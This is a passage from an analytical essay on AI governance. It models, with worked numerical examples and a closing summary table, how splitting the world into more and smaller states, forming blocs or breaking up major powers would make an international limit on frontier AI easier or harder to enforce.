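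Large projects put other strains on a small country. At full capacity, the UAE's campus could use a quarter as much power as the whole country now demands, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). Iran has also named the project as a target. Stan (2026) reported in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* that the UAE is now replacing the single site with a network of smaller, hardened ones. A small country that hosted forbidden AI work would be exposed in the same way, though dispersed and hardened sites would also be harder for inspectors to check or for other states to disable.

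Small states usually depend more on foreign trade, which makes them easier to sanction. In the previous section's example, a lone outsider among ten states lost 27 if all the others refused to trade with it. If trade between two states is proportional to the product of their sizes, a lone outsider among forty states would lose about 7.3, more than the 5 it earns from hosting. Each of the other 39 states would lose only about 0.19 from the embargo, compared with 3 for each of the nine in the ten-state example, so they would have less reason to leave the embargo to others.

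Yet a state can be too small for a trade embargo to work. A state with 1% of the world would lose about 3 in trade and expect to lose 1 from the danger, so a gain of 5 from hosting would still be worthwhile. The other states would have to deny it that gain by keeping out the developer or the chips.

### Blocs and regional treaties

Small states can undo some of the effects of fragmentation by deciding together, as the European Union's 27 members already do to some extent by sharing one AI law. Blocs could also help in the forty-state example, where each state would lose 25 in a disaster and gains 5 from defecting, and all defect if they act alone.

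Under the earlier tests of stability, a single self-enforcing treaty would have 26 members. If one of them left, the remaining 25 would no longer find restraint worthwhile, so no member would leave. But the 14 states outside the treaty would keep defecting, and the chance of disaster would be 77%.

Suppose that 39 of the forty states form thirteen blocs of three, and that each bloc decides as one. If only the fortieth state defects, a bloc that also defected would gain 5 per member but add about 6.1 to each member's expected loss, so it refrains. If one member left its bloc to defect alone, restraint would no longer be worthwhile for the other two, and they would defect as well. The member that left would then expect a net loss of 3.6, compared with 2.5 if it had stayed. All thirteen blocs can therefore hold, and the chance of disaster falls to 10%, all of it due to the fortieth state. That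 state gains nothing by joining a bloc, because the other three members would still refrain if it left.

Blocs can make restraint possible among small states, but they don't guarantee it, because the blocs still have to trust each other. Each bloc will refrain if it expects no more than two defectors elsewhere. If it expects three or more, it does better to defect, and the whole arrangement can collapse.

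*International environmental agreements with asymmetric countries* (Hagen and Eisenack, 2014) finds something similar in models of regional climate treaties, comparing one treaty with two parallel ones. If each extra cut in emissions is worth as much as the last, more countries cut under two treaties. Each treaty holds because its remaining members would stop cutting if one more left, as in the blocs of three. If each extra cut is worth less than the last, the second treaty adds nothing, because one group cuts emissions while the other free-rides. Restraint in the forty-state example fits neither case, since it becomes more valuable as more states refrain.

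*Regional versus global cooperation for climate control* (Asheim, Froyn and colleagues, 2006) derives the advantage of two regional agreements, mentioned earlier, from a model of repeated dealings in which agreements must be renegotiation-proof. But a second treaty may help less in a more fragmented world. According to a VoxEU column on research by Osmani and Tol, it makes a noticeable difference when there are few countries but hardly any when there are many. If only a small group joins each treaty, two treaties among many countries still leave most of them outside. The column suggests negotiating with the twenty or so largest emitters instead. For AI, the equivalent would be to negotiate first with the states that have frontier developers or make advanced chips.

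Smaller agreements could also divide the problem by subject. *Contrasting future paths for an evolving global climate regime* concludes that a single system of national emission targets might be more cost-effective, but that several loosely coordinated agreements on separate parts of the problem would probably cut emissions more. For AI, chipmaking states could agree on exports while states with large data centres agreed on inspections. The export agreement would need only a few members, however many small states there were.

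Size also affects who is willing to join a bloc. Agrawal's *Limits to Competition* (2023) used a model with three jurisdictions and found that a common tax set by two of them raised more revenue overall than a minimum rate for all three. But without payments, two jurisdictions of different sizes would join only if the difference was small. Vrijburg and de Mooij (2009) found that partial agreements on corporate tax were unlikely to work for small countries and could hinder a global agreement, which was feasible only among countries of similar size. Splitting the world into equal pieces might therefore do less harm than splitting it into a few large states and many small ones.

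### When the pieces can build frontier AI

The effect of fragmentation depends greatly on which countries split. Only a few countries develop frontier AI, and the United States and China have a long lead over the others, as Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* shows.

If 100 states that could never build frontier AI split into 200, the number of states able to defect on their own would not change. The new states could still host foreign developers or help smugglers move chips. They could also block a treaty that needed every country's ratification, but not one that took effect once the frontier states had ratified it.

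The breakup of a large power that has been keeping to a limit is more dangerous. Suppose it has 40% of the world and refrains from defecting because it would gain 20 but expects to lose 40. It then splits into four equal states, each still able to build frontier AI and gain 20 from it. Each now expects to lose only 10, so all four defect, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 34%. The gain might also grow, because the new states could fear each other. They would also start with similar knowledge and equipment, so none would have the lead that lets a developer take precautions.

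If a country that has been ignoring the limit breaks up, the world could become safer for a time. Suppose a dangerous system takes 100 units of computing power and the country has 160. If it splits into four states with 40 each, none can build the system alone. If better methods halve the requirement every year, as in an earlier example, the split delays the system by about 16 months, provided the four states don't pool their chips.

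However, chips would not divide that evenly. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that the site will have computing power equal to 5.1 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2028. That is about 30% of the world total in Stanford HAI's 2026 report, in a US state with about two million people. An independent New Mexico would have the data centre on its territory, but Oracle owns the chips, OpenAI uses them, and most of the people who know how to build frontier models live elsewhere.

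When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus were left with thousands of Soviet nuclear warheads, but Moscow kept control of the launch codes. By 1996 all three had sent the warheads to Russia in return for security assurances and aid. AI would be harder to hand back, because a new state could keep a copy of a model's weights. Future governments may also be less willing to trust such assurances, since Russia later invaded Ukraine.

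Smaller jurisdictions can therefore make a limit on frontier AI easier or harder to keep, depending on the conditions in the table.

| Effect of fragmentation | Effect on the limit | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| More states must comply | Harder to keep | The new states can build or host dangerous AI |
| Each state bears less of the world's loss | Harder to keep | The gain from defecting doesn't shrink as much |
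| Each citizen's risk of death | No change | The disaster kills everyone |
| States compete to offer light rules | Harder to keep | Developers can move easily and get power quickly |
| States become more similar in size | Easier to agree on | The split breaks up the giants rather than the small states |
| States depend more on imported chips | Easier to keep | The main suppliers enforce the limit |
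| Trade sanctions cost each member less | Easier to keep | The target's trade is worth more than its gain from hosting |
| Small states form blocs | Easier to keep | Each bloc decides as one and trusts the others |
| A restrained power splits up | Harder to keep | The pieces can build frontier AI and gain enough from it |
| An unrestrained power splits up | Easier for a time | No piece has enough computing power, and they don't pool it |
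| States without frontier AI split up | Little change | They don't host foreign developers or hold a veto over the treaty |
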